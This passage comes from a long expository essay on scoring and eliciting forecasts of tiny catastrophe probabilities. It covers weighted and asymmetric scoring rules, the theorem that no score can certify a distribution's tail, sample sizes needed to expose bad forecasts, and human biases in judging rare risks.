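No weight function could push the low expert's expected loss above 100 dollars. Understating a risk costs a forecaster money only if the event happens, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying a million dollars is an expected loss of 100 dollars. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000,000, the ceiling would be one dollar. So extra weight near zero can make understatement count for more relative to overstatement, but only a larger fine can raise the ceiling, and there are limits to what anyone can make an expert pay.

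Large penalties also distort the answers of risk-averse forecasters. The risk-averse forecaster who believed the probability was 1 in 1,000,000 but reported 1 in 1,000 under the log score would report about 9% under the Itakura–Saito loss, if each point mattered as much to them under both rules. The official could avoid most of this distortion by making each point worth far less.

Buja and colleagues worry instead about fitting statistical models. The log score already puts infinite weight near both 0 and 1, and fitting a model that is too simple for the data to both extremes can make it perform badly at each. They prefer to put most of the weight around the thresholds that matter for the decision. For the official, that might mean a weight that peaks near 1 in 10,000 instead of one that keeps growing as the probability approaches zero.

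### Winkler's asymmetric rules

In 1994 Robert Winkler, a specialist in decision analysis, proposed a family of rules built around a baseline. Under the Brier and log scores, an honest forecaster expects the worst score at a probability of 50%. But for a rare event the forecast that takes no skill is the event's usual frequency, which may be 1 in 1,000. Winkler's rules rescale a standard score so that anyone who reports the baseline $c$ gets 0 whatever happens and a perfect forecast gets 1, with higher scores better. Applied to the Brier score, this gives

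$$\frac{(c-x)^2-(q-x)^2}{T},$$

where $T$ is $c^2$ for reports below the baseline and $(1-c)^2$ for reports above it.

With a baseline of 1 in 1,000, Winkler's rule gives about a million times more weight below the baseline than above it. But the weight is constant below the baseline, so the rule has the same problem as the Brier score on a smaller scale. If the truth is 1 in 10,000, an expert who said 1 in 100 has a regret of 0.81, while an expert who said 1 in 1,000,000 has a regret of only 0.0098, though both are off by a factor of 100. One advantage of the rule is that its penalty is limited, with a worst possible score of −1,999 for a report of zero. The rule suits someone who wants to know whether a forecaster can beat the baseline, but it is much less useful for distinguishing 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a billion.

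### Forecasts of how many people would die

An official may want more than a single probability. Karger and colleagues suggest giving forecasters a set of chances, such as 50%, 1% and 0.1%, and letting them choose the death toll that matches each one. Enough of these answers together describe a whole probability distribution.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is a common score for a distribution. For each possible death toll $z$, it computes the Brier score for whether deaths will exceed $z$, then adds up the results. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies each Brier score by a weight $w(z)$ before adding. This weight depends on the death toll, unlike $\omega(t)$, which depends on the level of probability.

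Multiplying the final score by a weight that depends on what happened makes a proper scoring rule improper. If the scorer multiplied all penalties by 1,000 whenever the catastrophe occurred, someone who believed its probability was 1 in 1,000,000 would do best by reporting about 1 in 1,000.

Judging forecasters only after disasters has the same effect, and it is common. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter, though the scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulates a perfect forecaster, who uses all the available information, and an "extremist", who has the same information but always predicts a value 2.5 units too high. Their mean squared errors were 0.67 and 6.96 over all cases, but 2.12 and 1.61 over the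 highest 5% of outcomes, where the extremist looked better. The threshold-weighted CRPS, with all its weight on that same range of high values, gave the perfect forecaster the better score, 0.018 against 0.575.

The censored likelihood score is a weighted version of the log score. If the outcome falls outside the region of interest, the score is minus the logarithm of the total probability the forecaster gave to outcomes outside it. If the outcome falls inside, the score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome.

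For example, let the region of interest be a disaster that kills at least 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. Two forecasters both give this a chance of 1 in 1,000. Ana gives 0.09% to a toll between 800 million and 4 billion and 0.01% to anything higher. Ben gives 0.05% to each. The threshold-weighted score here puts equal weight on two questions, whether deaths will exceed 800 million and whether they will exceed 4 billion:

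| Deaths | Threshold-weighted: Ana | Threshold-weighted: Ben | Censored likelihood: Ana | Censored likelihood: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00000101 | 0.00000125 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 0.998 | 0.998 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 6 billion | 1.998 | 1.997 | 9.2 | 7.6 |

The threshold-weighted score barely separates Ana and Ben because it consists of Brier scores. The censored likelihood separates them clearly, but only if the disaster happens. Even a large disagreement between them about the chance of a million deaths would not affect either score.

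A related rule, the conditional likelihood score, depends only on how a forecaster divides the probability inside the region. Someone who gave the whole disaster a 1 in a billion chance, but split it the way Ben does, would get Ben's score. Allen (2023) points out in *Weighted scoringRules* that this score is undefined for a forecaster who gives the region zero probability. He recommends rules of this kind only if the events are not rare or every outcome has some weight, which excludes the simplest use for catastrophes.

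Weighting doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell which forecaster is right. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could distinguish a correct forecast from one with the wrong tails. When the weight covered only the far tail, the ordinary log score did much better than the weighted ones. This fits the Neyman-Pearson lemma, under which the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the ratio of the probabilities they assign to all the data. Allen accepts that weighted scores may be less powerful, but thinks the differences they do detect are easier to interpret.

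The CRPS also causes a problem when scores are averaged over questions, because it has the same units as the outcome. A question about pandemics, with tolls in the millions, would far outweigh one about chemical accidents. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, developed a rescaled version to address this. In their example, places with light rain have built their drains for light rain, so an accurate rainfall forecast matters as much there as in places with heavy rain.

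### Why no score can certify the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule, however it is weighted, can show whether a forecaster has the far tail right, including disasters larger than any on record. If a heavier-tailed alternative to the true distribution exists, then for any gap in expected score, however small, there is a forecast with the wrong tail that scores within that gap of the true distribution.

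The proof mixes a little of $F$ into the truth. Let the forecast be $F$ with weight $\lambda$ and $G$ with weight $1-\lambda$. Brehmer and Strokorb show that the regret of this mixture is at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\times(\text{the regret of reporting } G \text{ if } F \text{ were true}).$$

The term in brackets is a fixed number, so the regret goes to zero as $\lambda$ shrinks. But for any $\lambda$ above zero, $F$ accounts for nearly all of the mixture's probability far enough into the tail, because $G$ has almost none there. Suppose AI accidents can actually kill at most a million people, and a forecaster mixes in a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. The largest possible death toll in the forecast rises from a million to eight billion, while the expected log score gets worse by about a trillionth.

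Asking for the largest possible toll directly doesn't work either. Suppose an expert is unsure between two theories, one in which at most a million people could die and one in which everyone could. If the expert gives the second theory any weight, the correct answer is eight billion. But the difference in expected score between the two answers changes smoothly with that weight. If a million scores better when the weight is zero, it must still score better when the weight is tiny, even though it is now the wrong answer. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of well-behaved questions would let the official work out the largest possible toll.

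The theorem is about how whole distributions behave infinitely far out, or at their upper end, so it doesn't affect the official's original question about one specified event. The probability that at least 800 million people die is a single number with a unique best report under any strictly proper rule, and a report that is wrong by a factor of 100 always has some regret, however small. The theorem does apply to whether the event is possible at all, since a report of one in a trillion has almost no regret when the true probability is zero.

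It also covers only forecasts with a heavier tail than the true distribution. A forecaster who gives zero probability to death tolls that could occur still has an infinite expected log score.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues think people have read too much into the result. They point out that mixing a tiny amount of an extreme distribution into a forecast can also change its variance by any amount while barely changing the expected score, and nobody concludes from this that scoring rules are useless for ordinary forecasts. A score can judge a forecast only where there are data, so no method could detect an admixture too small to show up in the sample. That seems right, and Brehmer and Strokorb note that less extreme features, such as a high quantile, are easier to elicit. The official can ask which death toll has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, and score the answer with a proper scoring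 rule.

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, get around the theorem by scoring only the ratios of the largest observations to a high threshold that rises as the sample grows. For the heavy-tailed distributions they study, these ratios follow a simple power law in the limit, and a strictly proper score can then distinguish one power from another. They used the method to rank five models of car insurance claims. The method needs many large observations, which insurers have, but there is no sample of extinctions. A death toll also can't follow a power law beyond the size of the population.

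### Checking the tail separately

Calibration tests offer another approach. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that using a whole class of scoring rules together doesn't escape the theorem. They propose two checks for outcomes above a high threshold:

- Occurrence: do outcomes exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts implied?
- Severity: when an outcome does exceed it, is the size of the excess in line with the forecast?

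The severity check finds where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution above the threshold. If the forecasts are good, these positions should be spread evenly from 0 to 1.

A forecaster can pass either check and fail the other. Someone who gives every large disaster ten times its true probability fails only the check on occurrence, because the relative probabilities of different sizes are still right. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who fails only the other check. This forecaster knows nothing about the next event and draws its typical size at random from the correct range. On average, the forecast probabilities of exceeding the threshold are exactly right. But the largest outcomes come mostly from situations where the typical size is large, and the forecaster doesn't know when those are, so the forecasts badly understate how far outcomes will exceed the threshold.

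A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in the tail. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested three kinds of model for UK wind speeds, from simple statistical formulas to generative neural networks. None gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds, and making the models more flexible didn't solve the problem. Training them with a weighted score or a penalty for poor tail calibration could improve calibration for extreme winds, but made it worse for ordinary winds.

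Both checks need outcomes above the threshold, and for AI catastrophes there may be none. An official could still use the checks on smaller harms, such as the cost of AI-related accidents. It may be reasonable to hope that forecasters who do well on those also do well on catastrophes, but the checks can't confirm it.

### Should the rule punish understatement more?

Karger and colleagues want proper scoring rules to act as a "methodological firewall" between accuracy and advocacy, and would leave any asymmetry to policymakers. They think skewed rules would confuse and frustrate forecasters and damage the field's credibility. They also make the testable prediction that people who believe a catastrophe is imminent will most strongly favor rules that penalize understatement, and will overestimate the risks while denying that they do so for strategic reasons.

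Much of this argument is about improper rules, such as the thousandfold penalty that turns a belief of 1 in 1,000,000 into a report of 1 in 1,000, and it is persuasive against them. The objection about exaggeration doesn't apply in the same way to the Itakura–Saito loss, which also penalizes understatement more than overstatement, because an honest report still gives the best expected score.

Supporters of a skewed rule can also reply that the standard rules aren't neutral, since both penalize overstating a probability by a given factor more than understating it by the same factor. Someone has to choose the weight function, even if they choose a flat one. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice should depend on the use. Auditors looking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer methods that err on the high side, while people who worry about false alarms should prefer methods with less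 bias.

Such weighting still calls for caution, because readers of the same forecast have different thresholds, and a weight that suits one may not suit another. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues say that the forecast's user, not the forecaster, should choose the weight, but this helps only if there is one main user. An official could also count the stakes twice by picking advisers with a rule that is lenient towards overestimates and then multiplying their probabilities by eight billion lives.

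Karger and colleagues seem right about the probabilities that go to policymakers, but judging the forecasters is a separate matter. Once honest forecasts are on record, anyone can rescore them with a different weight function. The official could pay experts by the log score and then check whether the same experts still rank highest at $\alpha=1.5$ and $\alpha=2$. If the ranking changes, the official has to decide which mistakes would do more harm.

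## How many resolved forecasts does it take to expose a bad tiny probability?

Exposing a bad tiny probability can take anywhere from a few hundred to several million resolved forecasts, depending on how far apart the competing forecasts are and whether the forecasters answered the same questions. If one forecaster keeps saying 1 in 100 and another keeps saying 1 in 1,000,000, then after about 300 shared questions on which no catastrophe occurs, the evidence favours the second by 20 to 1. If the forecasts are instead 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, it takes about three million such questions to favour the second by 20 to 1.

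### What a clean record shows

Suppose a surgeon has done $n$ operations without seeing a certain complication. If every operation independently carries the same chance $p$ of that complication, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. This falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. If $p$ were above $3/n$, the surgeon would therefore have less than a 5% chance of seeing no complications, and statisticians call $3/n$ the upper 95% confidence limit for $p$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember this rule when they read that an operation has a complication rate of zero.

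Ruling out probabilities above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases without an event. Ruling out probabilities above 1 in 1,000,000 takes about three million. If one event occurs in $n$ cases, the upper limit on the probability rises from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

A record with no events can be evidence against a high probability, but it does little to show which lower probability is right. With 3,000 cases, the chance of seeing no events is 5% if the probability is 1 in 1,000, but 97% if it is 1 in 100,000 and 99.7% if it is 1 in 1,000,000. Seeing no events therefore hardly helps distinguish the last two. A question about whether a catastrophe will happen within ten years supplies only one case per decade. Even thirty years without a catastrophe, treated as independent, would only put an upper bound of about 10% on the yearly risk.

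The upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use upper limits to be conservative can go wrong when they feed those numbers into later calculations. Suppose each of a hundred hazards has gone 1,000 trials without occurring. Someone who gives each hazard its upper limit of 0.3% will expect 300 events in the next 1,000 trials of each. But the hundred records together make 100,000 trials without an event, which puts the upper limit on the average probability at 0.003%, or about three events. The paper argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends stating one's real uncertainty about the probability and using all of it.

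### The trillion-forecast objection

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that track records cannot reveal who overestimates rare events. Its main evidence is a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities of these events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every probability exactly. G knows them too but never forecasts below 1%, even when the true probability is 1 in 1,000,000. How many forecasts must each make before F has a 95% chance of getting the better average score?

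Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that exposing a bad tiny probability takes on the order of a hundred million resolved forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

A footnote sketches the calculation. G's floor is $\varepsilon$, here 0.01. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the events have probabilities below the floor, and F and G forecast equally well on the rest. Below the floor, G's average regret is of order $\varepsilon$ under the log score and $\varepsilon^2$ under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the gap between the forecasters is therefore of order $\varepsilon^2$ under the log score and $\varepsilon^3$ under the Brier score. Each forecaster's scores also vary by chance, with a variance given in the footnote as about 0.1 under both rules. The noise in an average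 of $N$ scores shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so detecting the gap takes $N$ of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ for the log score and $1/\varepsilon^6$ for the Brier score.

The footnote leaves out the constants, but they are easy to restore. When the true probability is $p$, G's log regret is about $\varepsilon-p-p\ln(\varepsilon/p)$. Averaging this over all events, including the ones above the floor where it is zero, gives $\varepsilon^2/4$. The Brier regret is $(\varepsilon-p)^2$, which averages $\varepsilon^3/3$. Call this average gap $d$, and let $v$ be the variance of a single score, which works out at 0.25 for the log score and 0.039 for the Brier score. The difference between two independent averages has variance $2v/N$. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, so F needs

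$$N=\frac{1.645^2\times 2v}{d^2}.$$

Exposing the bad probability takes about $22/\varepsilon^4$ resolved forecasts with the log score, or 2.2 billion, and about $1.9/\varepsilon^6$ with the Brier score, or 1.9 trillion. If anything, Narayanan and Kapoor overstated how well the log score detects such errors.

### What changes when both answer the same questions

The numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. Nearly all the noise comes from events with probabilities well above 1%, where F and G are equally good but one may get luckier questions or outcomes. If they answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99% of them, so those questions give both the same score and add no noise to the comparison.

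Only the questions below the floor matter. When such an event fails to happen, G's log score is worse than F's by about $\varepsilon-p$. When it does happen, G's is better by $\ln(\varepsilon/p)$. The variance of the difference is therefore about $p\,(\ln(\varepsilon/p))^2$, which averages $\varepsilon^2/4$ over all questions. For the Brier score, *Who has the best probabilities?* gives the variance of the difference between two forecasts $q$ and $q'$ as $4p(1-p)(q'-q)^2$. With F and G this is about $4p(\varepsilon-p)^2$, and it averages $\varepsilon^4/3$. Write $w$ for this average variance, and the number of shared questions is

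$$N=\frac{1.645^2\,w}{d^2},$$

or about $11/\varepsilon^2$ for the log score and $8/\varepsilon^2$ for the Brier score.

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| G's average disadvantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Variance of one forecaster's score | 0.25 | 0.039 |
| Variance of the difference on a shared question | 0.000025 | 0.0000000033 |
| Forecasts needed from each, different questions | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
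| Forecasts needed from each, same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Shared questions below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

So the Brier score's enormous handicap disappears. Its penalty for G's habit is tiny, but on shared questions the noise is tiny as well. (The normal approximation is slightly optimistic here, because only about five of the events below 1% happen. A more careful calculation gives roughly 140,000 questions for the log score and 100,000 for the Brier score.)

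In practice, a scorer can keep only the questions on which F went below 1%, which reduces the number to ask from 100,000 to a little over a thousand. At a minute per question, that is about three days of work for each forecaster.

The correction doesn't require knowing the true probabilities, because the events' randomness cancels when comparing forecasters who answer the same questions. Aldous and Bruss give this reason for the Brier score, and Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, prove a more general result that covers both rules. As the number of questions grows, the difference between two forecasters' average scores converges on the difference between their true average losses, and the error in this estimate is approximately normal.

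To put a margin of error on that difference, a scorer needs a rough estimate of $p(1-p)$. The usual shortcut is to replace it with its largest possible value, 1/4. This works well for elections and football matches, but for G's habit it would multiply the number of questions needed under the Brier score by about a hundred. A better method, from Lai and colleagues, is to group events of similar risk into buckets and estimate the variance from the outcomes in each bucket. If the risks within a bucket differ, the margin of error tends to be too wide, which is safer than too narrow.

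G's habit is detectable even without F. Of the events to which G gives exactly 1%, only about 0.5% happen. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 95% chance of detecting this after about 3,200 such forecasts. The trillion figure comes from averaging these informative forecasts with all the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that forecasters answer different questions, which multiplies the number of resolved forecasts needed by about 20,000 under the log score and 20 million under the Brier score. An official who commissions the forecasts can avoid this by asking every forecaster the same questions. The assumption fits sites where people choose their own questions, because overall averages there compare performance on different events. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that readers may quibble with their assumptions.

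### What survives of the objection

Much of the difficulty remains for the rarest risks. If G's floor were 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1%, by the same calculation we would need about 11 million shared questions with true probabilities below one in a million, and no such list exists.

Large disagreements are much cheaper to settle. If one forecaster says $q$ and the other says $r$ on each of $n$ questions, and nothing happens, the evidence favours the lower forecast $r$ by a factor of about $e^{n(q-r)}$. This is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the results under one forecast divided by their probability under the other. It reaches 20 when $n$ is about $3/(q-r)$:

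| Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Event-free shared questions for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 330,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

The number of resolved forecasts needed to expose an exaggerated probability depends mainly on the exaggerated probability itself, so an ordinary tournament could supply enough for the first row. It could not supply enough for the fourth, at least with human forecasters, because someone who answered one question a minute for forty hours a week would need more than two and a half years. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 1 in 1,000,000 over 1 in 100 also don't show that the lower number is right. The true probability could be 1 in 10,000, and the table would look much the same.

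All these numbers also depend on the events being independent, but catastrophic risks often share causes. If a million copies of one AI model run for a day without an accident, and an accident requires a condition that would affect every copy at once, the million runs amount to a single trial. Weaker dependence can also make a large set of forecasts much less informative. Suppose each event has a 0.5% chance, but once any one of them happens, each of the others has a 1.5% chance. The frequency of events will then never be more reliable than the frequency among about 100 independent ones, however many such questions the official adds.

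Dependence over time is less of a problem than dependence among a thousand linked questions that all resolve together. The theorem of Lai and colleagues allows the probability of each event to depend on earlier events, as long as the forecasters can revise their answers in light of those events.

Skill at forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would or should believe this, and they argue that AI extinction is just as unlike anything forecasters have been scored on. This seems right about knowledge, since a good record on earthquakes doesn't show that someone understands AI. But habits with numbers seem more likely to carry over. A person who says 1% whenever something sounds remote, on hundreds of unrelated topics, has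 probably done the same for AI. Shared questions can expose that habit, but they don't show what probability the person should have given instead.

### Why scoring only the disasters goes wrong

If forecasters are judged only on the disasters that happened, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy, and a skilled forecaster is bound to look bad. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Judging forecasters this way is tempting when there are so few events to go on, and journalists often do it. The Guardian, for example, ran the headline "He told us so" in 2009, after the financial crisis.

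Two forecasters answer 10,000 questions, each about a disaster with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. The honest forecaster says 0.1% every time and the alarmist says 50%. About ten of the disasters happen. On those ten, the honest forecaster's log score is 6.9 and the alarmist's is 0.69 (lower is better), so the alarmist looks ten times better. Over all 10,000 questions, the honest forecaster averages 0.008 and the alarmist 0.69.

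A proper scoring rule can still favor a worse forecaster if someone picks the cases by their outcomes. On the highest 5% of outcomes in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the "extremist" who always aims too high beat the perfect forecaster under the log score too, scoring 1.88 against 2.30 (lower is better). The reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then sees the extremes coming as well, but few people would call catastrophes highly predictable.

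Human extinction produces the opposite bias. Anyone still around to score the forecasts will know that extinction hasn't happened, so the lowest forecast always gets the best score.

Sorting cases by what the forecasters said avoids the bias. If a scorer collects every question to which the alarmist gave 50% and finds that 1 in 1,000 of those events happened, that is unbiased evidence that the alarmist's forecasts were far too high. Choosing the questions on which F went below 1% also sorted cases by forecast, so it introduced no bias.

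### Designs that can work

Earthquake researchers already run something close to the ideal test. They divide a region into small cells, and every forecasting model estimates the chance of an earthquake in each one. Most of these probabilities are tiny. The Italian forecast in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* covers 8,993 cells and gives the probability that each will have at least one earthquake of magnitude 4.95 or more within five years.

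Even so, the scores may not show which model is better. The paper considers 10,000 cells, where one model assigns each cell a 1 in 1,000 probability of an earthquake and another assigns a third of that. This works out to about ten expected earthquakes under the first model and three under the second. The scorer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the expected difference in score and names a winner only if the interval excludes zero. Under the log score, the scorer can name a winner about 30% of the time if the higher forecast is true and 15% of the time if the lower one is.

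A direct likelihood-ratio comparison reaches a verdict more often. It takes no extra data, because the log scores already give the ratio. Suppose the scorer names a winner when the ratio reaches 20 to 1, which here means nine or more earthquakes for the higher forecast and three or fewer for the lower:

| True chance per cell | Right verdict, confidence interval | Right verdict, likelihood ratio | Wrong verdict, likelihood ratio |
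|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 67% | 1% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 15% | 57% | 0.7% |

The likelihood ratio does better because it only compares how well two stated forecasts fit the results, whereas the confidence interval allows the true chance to be anything. The likelihood ratio also favours the wrong model more often than the confidence interval, which does so at most 0.05% of the time. The likelihood ratio seems the better tool for an official who must lean towards one of two experts, but the interval is safer if both experts may be badly wrong.

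The same paper warns about scoring forecasters against each other. Some earthquake experiments used a "parimutuel gambling score", in which models bet against one another or against a reference model and share out the stakes. This score is improper except when only two models compete. With a reference model that was five times too high, the score almost never preferred the true forecast of 1 in 1,000, and it preferred a forecast that was three times too low in 33% of cases. Having forecasters answer the same questions removes the noise, but each forecast should still get its own score.

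The paper recommends checking before the results come in whether the expected amount of data could separate the forecasts. The official's two experts gave probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000. If they gave those probabilities on each of fifty questions and none of the events happened, the evidence would favour the lower forecaster by only 1.7 to 1, so fifty questions are too few.

Questions usually resolve on different days, and an official will want to check the scores along the way. Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if the official keeps checking and stops when the result looks good. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) develops intervals for the average difference in score that remain valid at all times, even if the two forecasters have different information. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel stress in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026)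 that the choice of scoring rule can change the ranking, so the official should also fix the rule beforehand.

Comparing two forecasters is much easier than picking the best of hundreds. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. A contestant whose typical error was 10 percentage points beat one whose error was 15 points in 78% of tournaments. But when 300 contestants competed, with typical errors from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate never won. The best contestants all made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score, while some of the many weaker ones made errors that happened to lean towards the actual outcomes. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, Niall MacKay describes winning his mathematics department's 2010 World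 Cup tournament by 0.002 points over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

An official could therefore give every expert the same set of about 1,400 questions about unlikely events, drawn from many unrelated companies, countries and technologies and due to resolve within a year. If the true chances were spread evenly below 1%, about seven of the events would happen. That would be enough to expose an expert who never gives a probability below 1%, but 1,400 questions are far too few to distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

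## Do people overstate or understate tiny probabilities?

People tend to overstate a tiny probability when someone names an unlikely event and asks for a number, and to understate it when they trust an argument or calculation that rules the event out. The official's two experts could therefore both be wrong. The one who said 1 in 100 may have given the smallest number that came to mind, and the one who said 1 in 1,000,000 may have relied on a model that leaves something out.

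### Judging causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 74 people in Oregon how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution kills 1,000, so that everyone had a reference point. These are some of the typical answers (geometric means):

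| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Chance per person per year | Answer, car-accident group | Answer, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 1 in 100 million | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 1 in 2.3 million | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 1 in 1.9 million | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 1 in 110,000 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1 in 5,300 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 1 in 980 | 10,668 | 4,737 |

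People overstated deaths from botulism by a factor of 190 in one group and 44 in the other, and understated deaths from diabetes by factors of 18 and 38. On the whole, the car-accident group's answers were too high for causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year (an annual chance of roughly 1 in 260,000) and too low for causes that kill more. In the electrocution group, the answers changed from too high to too low at about 250 deaths a year (roughly 1 in 820,000).

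People in this study badly understated a probability of 1 in 5,300, which is small, even though textbooks often cite the study as proof that people overstate small probabilities. Whether people overstated or understated a probability depended on how rare the cause was compared with the others on the list. Someone who knows little about a quantity will usually guess near the middle of the range they have in mind, which makes estimates of the lowest numbers too high and estimates of the highest too low. The reference point also affected the answers, since the group that heard the larger number gave higher answers for 34 of the 41 causes.

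People seem to understate large ratios between causes of death more because they don't know the frequencies than because they have trouble with large ratios in general. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students to compare how often English words appear in print, which the students knew from their own reading, they did not shrink the large ratios as they had with causes of death. Warning people about the biases and telling them to avoid them didn't help.

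The study's other famous claim, that people overestimate how often dramatic causes such as homicides and tornadoes kill because the news is full of them, has held up less well. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original data along with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave dramatic deaths too much attention in all three countries, but only the American data from the 1970s showed a reliable matching distortion in people's judgments. However, Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, so his result doesn't show whether they overestimated all the rare ones.

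### How often are people wrong when they are nearly certain?

The same research group found the opposite error when it asked people how sure they were. In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) had people choose the more common of two causes of death and give the odds that they had chosen correctly. People gave odds of 100 to 1 or more about a quarter of the time, implying at most a 1% chance of being wrong, but they were wrong on about one in eight of those answers.

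So the kind of person who thinks botulism kills hundreds of people a year also underestimates the chance of being mistaken by a factor of twelve or more. Both are errors about small probabilities. A death from botulism is a vivid event, but the unlikely event in the second case is a flaw in the person's own knowledge, which people rarely picture.

Quiz questions may exaggerate overconfidence, because researchers like questions with surprising answers. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues found in 1991 that average overconfidence almost vanished when they drew their questions at random from a natural set, such as the populations of German cities. But that average covers all levels of confidence, so it is weak evidence about how often people are right when they give odds of 100 to 1. A question about a disaster nobody has seen before is also probably more like a trick question than a random one.

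### Risks people read about and risks they live with

People also treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it. When experimenters tell people they can either lose 3 for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, most accept the certain loss. When people instead learn about the same options by pressing two buttons and seeing the outcomes, most take the gamble (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021, *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*). They act as if they give the rare loss too much weight when it is described to them and too little when they learn about it from experience.

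*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) reports that the share of people who chose as if they underweighted an event with a probability of 5% or less was 13.3 percentage points higher when they had learned from experience than when they had learned from a description.

This is partly because someone who samples a 5% risk ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it happen. Hertwig and Wulff also describe a visitor to Seoul in 2017 who waited for sirens after a North Korean missile test while everyone else at the hotel went on with breakfast. South Koreans had lived through decades of such tests by then.

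But according to *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision*, people who learn from experience tend to overestimate how often a rare event occurred, even while they choose as if it hardly counted. An official therefore can't infer an expert's probability estimate from how relaxed the expert seems. These experiments mostly use probabilities of several per cent, and a few dozen trials are too few to teach anyone about a one-in-a-million risk.

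### What forecasting tournaments can show

Forecasting tournaments test people who have practised and know they will be scored. The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock and colleagues' entry in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* reports that the project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. The project also popularised the word "superforecaster" for someone with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments.

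These forecasters were well calibrated overall. Across three years of the tournament, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together reduced the gap to about 1 point. The most confident forecasts were the most overconfident, so events that people considered very unlikely happened somewhat more often than they had forecast.

An error of one percentage point matters little for a forecast of 30%, but for a forecast of 0.1% it can mean being wrong by a factor of eleven. The project's million forecasts covered only a little over 500 events, too few to show whether superforecasters make such errors. Even if perfectly calibrated forecasters had given every event a 1% chance, only about five would have happened. At 0.1%, most likely none or one would have. The tournament is good evidence about probabilities of 5% or 10%, weak evidence about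 1%, and almost no evidence about 1 in 10,000.

### What cheap contracts cost

Prediction markets provide far more unlikely events to study. On Kalshi and Polymarket, two large markets, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 5 cents can therefore be read as a probability of 5%. If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose money on average, the events happen less than 5% of the time. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias and have found it at racetracks since the 1940s.

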